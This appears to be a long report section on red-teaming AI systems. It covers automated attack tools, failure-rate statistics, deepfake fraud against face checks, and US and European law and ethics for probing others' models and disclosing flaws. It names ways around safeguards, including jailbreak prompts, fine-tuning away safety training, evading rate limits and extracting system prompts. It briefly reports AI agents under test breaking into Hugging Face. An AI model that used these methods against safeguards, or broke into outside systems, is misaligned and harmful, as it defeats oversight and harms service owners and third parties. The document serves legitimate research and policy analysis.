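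### Cost, coverage and control

Once a generator exists, producing another thousand test images takes very little work, but building it and checking its output can take a lot of time. The audit of skin cancer classifiers needed at least a week of training for each generator and several days' work from two dermatologists. Human judgement is cheaper when it requires no expertise. Balakrishnan and colleagues paid about a cent for each rating of their matched faces.

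More tests don't necessarily cover more kinds of failure. Perez and colleagues' trained attacker succeeded often, but mostly by repeating one trick. A small team with varied backgrounds might have found fewer failures but more kinds, though nobody ran that comparison.

Generators have a clearer advantage in controlled comparisons, such as between images of the same face with and without glasses. Photographs collected by hand would also differ in lighting, pose and age. Someone still has to check the edited images, but such comparisons would hardly be possible on a useful scale without a generator.

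### People set the goal, machines search

Most automated testing is already partly manual, because someone has to write down what the machine should look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much that wording matters. They took instructions that five organisations, including Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute, had given human testers, and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only that category, the middle one named loss of life, and the narrowest also named instructions for making a particular poison.

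One attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each of 45 sets of instructions and tried them on five open-weight models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. The broadest and narrowest instructions led to more successful attacks than the mid-level ones. Instructions that included examples also did better, while those that defined the harm did worse.

The result for level of detail is more reliable because Feffer and colleagues deliberately varied it within each set of instructions. The examples and definitions came with the original five texts, which differed in many other ways, and five texts are too few to separate the effects. The testers were language models, so human testers might respond differently to the same wording. Feffer and colleagues conclude that instructions limit which harms a test can find, and that anyone who publishes a success rate should publish the instructions too.

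People can contribute methods as well as goals. *AutoRedTeamer* (2025) presents a system that chooses from a library of attacks. On Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, it succeeded 75% of the time with attacks devised by people, 78% with attacks proposed by an AI agent, and 82% with both. These modest differences suggest that the two sets of attacks don't overlap completely.

Human judgement also matters at the end, when the attacks are scored. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* describes an attacker that accepts a new goal in ordinary language and searches for prompts that achieve it. The researchers would have preferred human judges but scored its success automatically, partly because judging whether a reply is really harmful takes specialist knowledge for some goals. Microsoft's team uses its open-source tool, PyRIT, to generate variations on a prompt, run attacks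 and score replies, while people choose the objectives and handle the difficult judgements.

### From failures found to a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 requests at random from a system's ordinary use, sends them to the system and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 0.3%. A higher failure rate would make this result less likely, so the tester can put the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. For n tests with no failures, where n is large, the upper limit at the same confidence is roughly 3/n.

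A service that receives a million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day at that limit. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need to run about three million random tests without a failure, and the judge would have to catch every failure that occurred.

Now suppose a guided search finds 100 requests that make the system fail. The overall failure rate is

p = Σ q(x)·f(x)

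where q(x) is the probability that a user's next request is x, and f(x) is the probability that the system fails on it. The search looks for requests with a high f and reveals nothing about q. If one request in 1,000 comes from the list and the system always fails on those, they contribute 0.1% to the failure rate. If the share is one in a billion, users will almost never meet these failures, yet the search would return the same list. Dividing 100 by the number of attempts doesn't help either, because the search chose its attempts for their likelihood of causing a failure.

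Sending the same prompt repeatedly gives an estimate of how often it produces a given result. When Microsoft's team tested an image generator for gender bias, it sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. If all 50 images for a prompt showed a male boss, the true share of female bosses could be as high as about 6%. Even an exact figure would apply only to that prompt, and the team would need usage records to know how often customers send similar ones.

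A guided search can also identify an area worth sampling at random. After its search found kinds of object that image generators handled poorly, SAGE used plain prompts to measure how often the generators left those objects out.

The failure rate matters less if the concern is a deliberate attacker, who can choose one request that works and send it repeatedly. A single reliable failure is then enough to justify a fix. If that failure occurs only once in 100,000 random requests, 1,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of finding it.

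### Do real attackers use these methods?

Developers may have little reason to defend against attacks that nobody uses. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers rely on simple tactics. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

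In July 2022, a security company's working phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites, was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, while others used decades-old tricks. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes blurred logos and added background patterns among 100 pages that got past the detector.

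Expertise can also save queries. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 and the third-placed team 608. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so the winners may have saved queries by spending more time. Research papers seldom account for such effort. Of 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort.

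The evidence is limited because the researchers inferred the phishers' methods from the finished pages, and an incident database contains only attacks that somebody noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet prove their claim. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders normally can't see the gradients or send queries.

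A phishing page must fool a person as well as the detector, and simple tricks that beat the detector can make the page less convincing to people. Yuan and colleagues showed 470 people screenshots of real and fake websites. The pages that had beaten the company's detector were easier to recognise as fake than ordinary phishing pages. The researchers also made four kinds of altered page that evaded a detector they had trained themselves. Three of these, with alterations such as a new background image or a row of small pictures at the bottom of the page, deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages. A phisher could therefore do better than the crudest tricks without using a GAN.

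### Synthetic faces at identity checks

Criminals use generated images and video against deployed face checks. Four people in Gujarat, India, are accused of using general-purpose AI services to animate victims' photographs so that the faces blinked. According to NDTV's *Gemini To Meta*, they played the videos to a system that checks for a live person, changed the phone numbers linked to the victims' national identity records, then opened bank accounts and took out loans. VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering* reports that money launderers in Vietnam used AI-generated videos of account holders to approve larger bank transfers.

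Few reports give both the number of attempts and the number of successes. A Hong Kong group that used a face-swapping program opened 54 bank accounts with stolen identity cards. It also applied for up to 90 loans and got four, according to The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program*. Lenders may have refused the others for reasons unrelated to the face check. Spanish police counted 38 attempts by a man who impersonated more than 30 people on video calls, but haven't disclosed how many worked. His disguise failed for a moment during a call and showed his real face, according to Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026).

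The largest reported loss was more than $77 million, according to MITRE (2023), a US non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In that attack, two people deceived the Shanghai tax office's face recognition service to send false invoices, according to AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities. AVID classes the attack as an adversarial example, a term that security databases use more loosely than researchers do.

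None of these accounts reports that the criminals trained a GAN against their target. A face-swapping program may contain a GAN, but one trained to produce convincing faces in general, not one trained on the responses of a particular bank's system. News and police reports rarely describe software in that much detail, so a more specialised attack could have gone unrecorded. But criminals have little reason to build one while simpler tools work. Group-IB, a security company that sells fraud protection, found deepfake image services for $10 to $50, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud*. It also recorded 8,065 attempts to get deepfakes past one financial institution's checks in eight months of 2025.

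Most of these criminals also had a particular victim's photograph or identity card, so they needed to look like that person. A DeepMasterPrint is instead meant to match somebody without the attacker knowing who. A bank that wants to test its defences against current fraud should therefore start with the tools that criminals buy. The biometric company iProov did this in an exercise that ATLAS added to its catalogue in 2025. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) reports that, in a test environment, iProov's testers used widely available face-swapping and virtual-camera software to pass an identity check under a false name.

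## When is it lawful to probe another party's AI system?

Whether a test is lawful depends mainly on where the model runs and what the tester has to get past to reach it. A tester who runs a model on their own computer usually has little to worry about beyond the model's licence. In the United States, querying a public service through a valid account is unlikely to be a crime, even if the terms of service forbid the test, though the company can close the account or sue for breach of contract. Breaking encryption or getting past a login is much riskier.

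Legal protection also depends on the purpose of the test. Most protections for researchers cover security research, which looks for flaws that an intruder could exploit. Someone who checks whether a face matcher rejects more Black women than white men is studying bias and often can't rely on those protections.

| Route to the model | Example | Main legal question in the United States |
|---|---|---|
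| Train or download it | Balakrishnan and colleagues' gender classifiers | What do the licences for the model and data allow? |
| License a product | Bontrager and colleagues' use of VeriFinger | Does the licence restrict testing or publication? |
| Query a public service | Buolamwini and Gebru's test of three gender classifiers | Do the terms forbid the test, and has the company told the tester to stop? |
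| Take it out of an app | DeGrave and colleagues' audit of two skin cancer apps | Did the tester have to break encryption, and do the app's terms forbid extraction? |

### Models on the tester's own computer

Computer-misuse laws punish people for accessing computers without permission, so they don't affect someone who attacks a model on their own machine. This is one reason so much of the research uses open models. The U.S. Copyright Office (2024), reviewing evidence from AI researchers, noted that independent evaluation was concentrated on Meta's downloadable models because researchers couldn't lose their accounts for testing them.

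Researchers have less freedom to probe a model they trained themselves if it runs on someone else's computers. Papernot and colleagues attacked digit classifiers that existed only in their own accounts, but Amazon and Google hosted two of them, so those companies' terms still applied.

With a licensed product, the licence is the main constraint. Many software licences forbid reverse engineering, and US courts have sometimes enforced these bans. In *Bowers v. Baystate Technologies* (2003), a federal appeals court enforced one even though copyright law might have allowed the copying. Such a ban would probably not cover a master-print search like the one on VeriFinger, because the search only feeds images to the matcher and reads its scores, which is how the product is meant to be used.

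Some licences also forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's consent. These clauses are easier to challenge. In 2003, a New York court stopped the software company Network Associates from using one. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard-form terms that prevent individuals from publishing assessments of a product's performance. Congress wrote the act for consumer reviews, so it's uncertain how far it protects an academic audit. The act also doesn't void a term that forbids the test itself.

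### Computer-misuse law and public services

The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. Prosecutors and companies used to argue that breaking a website's terms of service was enough to violate the Act.

The Supreme Court largely rejected this reading in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had used his own login to look up a licence plate for money, which his department's rules forbade. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it didn't matter. The majority compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but left open in a footnote whether a contract can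 lower the gate or only a technical barrier can.

A tester who signs up for a public service and sends it altered images is using access that the service offers to the public. Explicit permission, such as Clarifai gave Na and colleagues, makes the tester's legal position safer still.

*Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) is the case closest to a bias audit. Two computer scientists, Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, wanted to test whether job websites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex. They planned to create fictitious job-seekers and employers, which the sites' terms prohibited, and sued to establish that this would not be a crime. John Bates, a federal district judge in Washington, ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms does not by itself violate the CFAA. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the Supreme Court's reasoning a year later supports it.

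A tester has less protection once the company has told them to stop. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit found that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to collect data from Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and getting around a block on its IP addresses. The court accepted that breaking Facebook's terms would not have been enough without the letter. Someone who opens a new account after a personal ban is therefore at greater legal risk than someone who only ignores a rule in the terms.

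Attacks on face and fingerprint checks also risk exposing other people's accounts. If a generated face unlocks a stranger's account, the attacker has gained unauthorised access to its contents, no matter how open the face-matching service was. Bontrager et al. and Paik et al. avoided this problem by comparing image files instead of trying to log in as anyone.

### The Justice Department's promise

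In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy defines such research as testing done solely to find or fix a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used primarily to make such systems or their users safer.

Biased or offensive output doesn't clearly count as a security flaw. HackerOne (2025), a company that connects organisations with outside security testers, told the White House's science office that the policy doesn't explicitly cover AI red-teaming for non-security harms. It had already asked the department to add such research to the policy and argued that testers still faced legal risk.

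Another part of the policy does help some bias audits. Under it, creating fictional accounts on hiring, housing or rental websites against the sites' terms is not enough to justify federal charges. Wilson and Mislove's test matches this example almost exactly. The policy has no similar example for a tester who makes a chatbot produce racist text, though *Van Buren* should still help if the tester uses a valid account.

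The policy restrains only federal prosecutors, and the department can change it. States have their own computer-crime laws, and private companies can sue under the CFAA if they can show a qualifying loss, usually at least $5,000 within a year.

### Terms of service

Conduct that doesn't violate computer crime law can still breach a contract. The data company hiQ collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In April 2022, a federal appeals court ruled that this probably didn't violate the CFAA. In November, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ then accepted a judgment of $500,000.

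The Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the U.S. Copyright Office that terms for AI services may forbid users to bypass safety mechanisms or limit how many inputs they send. Gender Shades needed only 1,270 portraits, and a court would struggle to calculate damages for so few queries. Reputational damage from accurate findings is also a weak basis for a contract claim. An auditor of this kind is probably more likely to lose the account than to pay damages.

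That threat has materialised at least once. According to evidence before the U.S. Copyright Office, Midjourney twice banned Reid Southen after he reported that its image generator plagiarised existing pictures. It also added to its terms a warning of possible legal action against people who use the service to try to infringe intellectual property. Southen opened two more accounts, lost those too without a refund, and finished the project. In another study, researchers testing jailbreaks left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts got their account suspended and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese.

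Copying a model gives its owner a stronger grievance than measuring its errors, since the copy could replace a paid service. Shi and colleagues made a rough copy of DatumBox's text classifier from a few thousand labels. Besides any breach of contract, an owner might claim theft of a trade secret. Federal law treats reverse engineering as a legitimate way to learn a secret, but courts have set limits. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), an appeals court held that using a program to take tens of millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. Shi and colleagues collected far less data than that, but an attacker who wants an accurate copy of a large model might need many more labels than they did.

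### Section 1201 and the exemption refused in 2024

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans circumvention, which means getting past a technical barrier that controls access to a copyrighted work. Congress passed it in 1998, mainly to stop people from breaking the encryption on films and music. AI researchers worried about it because AI services run on copyrighted software that sits behind logins, usage limits and safety filters.

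Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. One already covers good-faith security research. In the round that ended in October 2024, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another that would cover research on bias in generative AI models.

Supporters then widened the request. Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024) asks for an exemption covering good-faith research into whether AI is trustworthy, "not limited to security or safety". The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the office about the value of the research. HackerOne says the department supported extending the exemption to researchers who test generative AI for bias. Opponents, including an app developers' association and groups representing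 copyright owners, objected that the proposal had no clear limits and that the real obstacle was the companies' terms.

The Librarian refused the exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably didn't infringe copyright, but it agreed with the opponents that an exemption wouldn't stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, because companies control who uses their online services. The office also concluded that the methods researchers had described probably weren't circumvention. Suzy Wilson, its general counsel, told reporters that the refusal was not a judgement on the research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*.

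The office's reasoning about each method is more useful to testers than the refusal.

| Method | Why it probably doesn't violate section 1201 |
|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | The tester gives the login system valid credentials and doesn't bypass it. |
| Spacing out queries to avoid a rate limit | The tester is staying within the limit, and OpenAI's own documentation explains how. |
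| Changing internet addresses to avoid a rate limit | A rate limit restricts how often people use a service, not whether they can reach it. |
| Jailbreak prompts | The system processes them like any other prompt, and a filter that lets through countless other prompts isn't controlling access. |
| Fine-tuning a model until its safety training weakens | Harmless fine-tuning can do this by accident, so safety training is a poor lock. |

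Hacking into the login system itself would be different, and the office described password checks as a standard example of an access control.

The office wrote that such methods were unlikely to violate section 1201 on the evidence it had, which it called thin on some points, and that it was not approving the use of new accounts to get around a ban. Cohen, in *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers*, describes the decision less cautiously, as stating clearly that the methods don't violate section 1201. The office's opinion doesn't bind a court, though a researcher facing a section 1201 claim could cite it. After *Power Ventures*, using a new account to get around a ban might also raise a CFAA problem, which the office had no reason to consider.

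The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a government agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed about accounts and rate limits but not about all jailbreaks. Developers often give a chatbot hidden instructions, called a system prompt. In NTIA's view, tricking the chatbot into revealing them circumvents a protection, because the developer trained it to keep them secret. Testing only whether the chatbot will write something offensive doesn't require extracting them.

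The office analyzed only generative AI offered as an online service, so it didn't consider pixel attacks on image classifiers. Its reasoning seems to apply to them too, because a tester submits an altered photograph the same way as an ordinary one, and a wrong label doesn't give the tester access to the classifier's code.

### Did section 1201 deter anyone?

The U.S. Copyright Office found no specific example of researchers abandoning a study because of section 1201, and noted that many papers had reported jailbreaks of commercial chatbots without apparent trouble. NTIA gave more weight to researchers who said that the law itself discouraged them, apart from the risk of losing an account.

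Published papers are weak evidence that researchers aren't deterred, because those who give up don't publish. Still, the office had reason to ask for more than general statements. An exemption could have made things worse by implying that any method it didn't mention was illegal. The Register also had reservations about letting people circumvent protections on servers they had no right to use, since answering large numbers of AI queries costs the owner money.

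As a compromise, NTIA suggested that the office interpret the existing security exemption to cover some biased or discriminatory output as a kind of security flaw. The office declined because nobody had formally asked for that change. It also doubted the change would help, since the exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the system owner's authorisation, and researchers testing closed services often have neither.

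Petitions for the next round of section 1201 exemptions closed in August 2026. Earlier that year, GitHub asked developers which section 1201 issues it should prioritise, as reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which will get a fuller review after opponents objected. The security research exemption, which Blaze and Bellovin petitioned to renew, should therefore last until October 2030.

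The office has sorted the proposals for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, though it is unclear from its overview whether AI research is among them. Supporters' comments are due on December 7, 2026, opponents' on February 22, 2027, and replies on March 22. Until new exemptions take effect in October 2027, bias researchers have to rely on the reasoning in the 2024 refusal.

### Models taken out of apps

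DeGrave and colleagues got the models for two skin cancer apps from the apps' files. The U.S. Copyright Office's 2024 decision offers little guidance on such cases, because the Office limited its analysis to online services after finding no evidence about AI on phones and other devices.

Legality depends most on whether the developer encrypted the model file. If the file is unprotected, a researcher can copy it from the app without circumventing anything, so section 1201 is unlikely to apply. Decrypting an encrypted file without permission meets the statute's definition of circumvention. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which commented on the refusal, thinks section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for good-faith AI research that isn't about security. For example, an audit of whether an app reacts to the tint of a photograph may protect patients, but it doesn't look for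 a security flaw.

Extracting a model also copies it. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that it is unsettled whether copyright protects AI models. If it does, a researcher could argue fair use. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), an appeals court accepted that defence from a company that had copied game code when it had no other way to study how the code worked. The developer could still sue for breach of contract if the app's terms forbid extraction. None of this affects the academic models in the same audit whose developers had released them for download.

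### Computer-misuse law in Europe and the United Kingdom

An EU directive from 2013 requires member states to punish intentional access to a computer system without right, at least where the intruder has breached a security measure and the case isn't minor. Its preamble adds that breaking terms of service should not by itself create criminal liability. A tester with a valid account should therefore be fairly safe from prosecution across most of the EU, much as in the United States after *Van Buren*. But member states may pass stricter laws than the directive requires.

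A few countries explicitly protect researchers. Since 2023, Belgium has allowed people to look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent if they do not intend harm, do no more than necessary and promptly report what they find to the owner and the national cybersecurity centre. Portugal added a similar protection in December 2025. Both laws concern security vulnerabilities, so they offer little protection to people auditing a system for biased decisions.

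The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a program or data knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the person breaks no security measure. Parliament included no defence for researchers. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government planned to create a defence for people who find and report vulnerabilities. The legality of bias research would still depend on whether the access was authorised.

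European law gives more freedom to people who study software they have licensed. Under the EU's Software Directive, a lawful user may observe and test how a program works while running it, and a contract can't take this right away. The UK has kept an equivalent rule. This would help someone who tests a licensed fingerprint matcher, as Bontrager and colleagues did. It would be less useful to someone who extracts a model from an app, because the directive allows decompilation only for narrower purposes, such as making programs work together, and it's unclear whether a file of model weights counts as a program.

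### Rights to data, and duties to test

The EU's Digital Services Act gives bias researchers a way to get data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, vetted researchers have been able to request internal data from these companies to study systemic risks, which include discrimination. The companies must also let qualifying researchers use data that is already public on their platforms.

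Terms of service don't override this duty. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because X's terms barred eligible researchers from collecting its public data. But the act gives researchers a right to data, not permission to attack the system that produced it, and it doesn't cover a small company's skin cancer app.

The EU's AI Act makes developers responsible for testing. High-risk systems must be accurate and robust and, where appropriate, must include measures against "adversarial examples", which are inputs designed to make them err. An amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose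 models have had to carry out adversarial testing. None of these provisions gives an outsider the right to run the tests.

### Real faces and data protection

Data protection law can apply even when the tester owns the model. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, a photograph of an identifiable person is personal data, even if it is a politician's portrait that anyone can download. The tester needs a legal basis for using the photograph and must keep it secure. Sending it to a company in another country may add conditions.

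Stricter rules apply when software processes a face to identify someone. They therefore cover a test of a face matcher, but not necessarily a test of a gender classifier. They also cover records of a person's race or ethnic origin, which an audit for racial bias may have to create. When these rules apply, the tester needs explicit consent or another exception, such as the one for scientific research, which requires safeguards and a basis in national or EU law.

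A face generated from random numbers avoids most of these requirements because it doesn't belong to anyone. This gives the matched faces that Balakrishnan and colleagues used a practical advantage over edited photographs of real people, who usually remain recognisable with different hair or skin tone.

### Company safe harbours

A company can remove much of the legal uncertainty by giving permission. The CFAA offence depends on a lack of authorisation, and section 1201 defines circumvention as something done without the copyright owner's authority. A company that publishes a safe harbour, a promise to treat certain research as authorised, therefore gives testers a defence against claims it might bring.

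HackerOne has published model wording for such promises. Companies that adopt its 2022 version, which covers security research, agree to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it and waive any conflicting terms of service. In January 2026, HackerOne added a version for AI research with similar commitments, including limited exemptions from a company's terms and support for researchers sued by a third party over authorised work.

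The tester should check which kind of research a promise covers. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy found that companies' policies on reporting vulnerabilities generally exclude flaws in an algorithm's behaviour and harms unrelated to security. A policy may therefore protect a researcher who reports a stolen password file but not one who reports a racist output.

A company that promises not to sue researchers may still close their accounts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues made this point in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), which the U.S. Copyright Office quoted when it refused the exemption. A study that needs months of queries could benefit more from guaranteed access than from legal immunity.

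No company can authorise tests on systems that belong to somebody else. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case may help establish who is responsible when a test affects outsiders.

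## What ethical limits apply to probing another party's AI system?

A lawful test can still do harm by burdening a service that other people rely on, giving criminals a working attack, or using people's faces without their consent. Keeping quiet about a fault can also do harm, especially if the vendor has little reason to look for it.

Testers who plan an attack should usually ask the company's permission first, but advance notice can spoil a test for discrimination. After auditors named the sellers of biased gender classifiers, the classifiers' error rates fell sharply, though possibly only on the task the auditors had measured. Synthetic faces keep real people out of the test itself, but the generator still has to be trained on photographs of real people.

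### Asking the company first

Before attacking Clarifai's celebrity recogniser, Na and colleagues got the company's permission to use its public service within an agreed budget, because they didn't want to disturb a commercial service. Their five attacks took about 100,000 queries. That probably caused Clarifai little trouble, but an outsider can't know how much spare capacity a service has. Asking also gives the tester a contact who can fix whatever the test finds. Na and colleagues' ethics statement mentions the permission, but not sending Clarifai the results.

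A company that is asked for permission to test its system can refuse or prepare for the test. It could improve the product only for the auditor's account, which would make the results look better than what other customers get. Civil rights groups that check landlords for racial discrimination have the same problem, so they send matched applicants of different races without warning.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) also tested Clarifai, along with Microsoft and Amazon, using 1,600 photographs of 80 celebrities. Clarifai's gender classifier was 19.1 percentage points less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The paper doesn't mention asking the companies for permission, and a company that expected such a result would have had a good reason to refuse.

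The two tests also placed very different demands on Clarifai. A small customer might send 1,600 ordinary photographs, but few customers would send 100,000 faces designed to make the product fail. A reasonable rule is that testers should ask permission before any test that could overload a service or reach other people's accounts, but need no special permission for ordinary queries to a public service.

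A company can also give permission in advance, without knowing who will test its product. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. They also wanted universities or nonprofits to decide which researchers get access, and to take responsibility for any misuse of their accounts, because companies can otherwise favour researchers they already know. Based on informal discussions among researchers, they report a strong impression that contacts at OpenAI help people get into its programmes.

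Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. OpenAI extended its legal promise to academic research on model safety after seeing a draft. HackerOne's template promise for AI research covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026). If a product runs on another company's model, the tester may have permission from only one of the two companies. OpenAI still chooses the members of its testing network and commissions their work, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* (2026).

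### What changed after auditors named companies

Buolamwini and Gebru sent their Gender Shades results to Microsoft, IBM and Face++ in December 2017, with the company names removed, and published them with the names in February 2018. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap in error rates, in percentage points, between the groups on which each classifier did best and worst. In the August 2018 test, every classifier did worst on darker-skinned women.

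| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within about seven months. IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced theirs, which suggests the audit had some influence. But there are no earlier figures for Amazon and Kairos, so nobody can say how much faster the named companies improved than those two.

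IBM tested the new version of its classifier and found an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17.0%. IBM had counted only answers in which the classifier was at least 99% confident. Publishing an audit's method makes such differences easier to spot.

The improvements may also have been narrow. When Raji, Gebru and colleagues ran their test in October 2019, the gaps in gender classification were down to 0.25 points for Microsoft and 0.5 for Amazon, which Raji and Buolamwini had named that January. Both companies still had gaps of about 29 points in age estimation, which the earlier audits hadn't covered. Part of the difference may be that age is harder to judge from a photograph. Still, an auditor who measures one task can't assume that a company will fix the others.

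Naming a company can also make its system harder to test again. IBM removed facial recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos put its own behind an expensive paywall. Raji, Gebru and colleagues point out that business customers may keep using a product after outside auditors lose access to it.

### How long to wait before publishing

In software security, a tester usually reports a flaw to the company privately and publishes it after an agreed period, typically 90 days. The delay gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers learn about it. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies they audited about seven weeks.

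This arrangement works less well for AI models. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines of code. But a model's wrong answers come from the same parameters as its right ones, so the developer may have to collect new data and retrain the model, which can introduce other errors. Retraining also may not work for long. Hu and Tan's malware generator, for example, got past the detector again after every round of retraining. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, argue that machine learning needs its own disclosure process for reasons like these.

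A flaw in one model can affect dozens of products built on it, as Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains. Separate models can also share a flaw if they have similar designs or training data. Telling only one developer about the flaw may therefore leave most of the affected companies unaware.

Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats security vulnerabilities differently from most flaws in a model's behaviour. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in August 2026, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish a security vulnerability in a publicly available system. A flaw meets the policy's definition of a security vulnerability only if a feasible technical fix exists. For most behavioural flaws, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer. It considers whether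 the developer is likely to fix the flaw in time and whether publication would help people choose safer products. It may also give no warning to companies that have retaliated against researchers.

A long delay in publishing is hard to justify for most bias audits. A table of error rates is little help to an attacker, while people the system misjudges and prospective buyers can use it immediately. Giving the company a few weeks' notice still makes sense, because the company may find a mistake in the audit.

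### One report for many companies

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporting a shared flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms. The year before, Longpre and other researchers had proposed remedying this with a standard report form and a central body to coordinate reports across the industry and track fixes, along with legal protection for testers (Stanford HAI, *A Framework to Report AI’s Flaws*, 2025).

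*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to testers who fear losing their accounts. The survey found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Few systems gave guidance on sexual images of children, although a tester who attaches such an image as evidence may be committing a crime.

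The same researchers built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one form into a report for several developers, security bodies and databases. It launched in July 2026 as a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Planned recipients include the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has long coordinated companies' responses to software flaws and can alert everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues have yet to measure whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. They warn that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI doesn't store the reports it produces.

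### The people in the photographs

An audit of a face analysis system can harm people outside the dispute between auditor and company. Raji, Gebru and colleagues examined their own celebrity test for such harms. The celebrities had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset, and the researchers had no practical way to ask. Including equal numbers from each group made this problem worse for Black celebrities, because the source collection had far fewer photographs of them. Each of those photographs was about twice as likely to end up in the test as one of a white celebrity.

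To compare error rates, the researchers had to sort everyone into male or female and darker or lighter, using ethnicity labels from celebrity fan websites as a guide. Such a test can't show how a system treats people who fit neither gender label. This matters in practice because face checks have locked transgender Uber drivers out of their accounts. But an auditor can't measure discrimination between groups without sorting people into them. A compromise is to use labels only for the comparison at hand and to describe them as judgements about appearance, not facts about identity.

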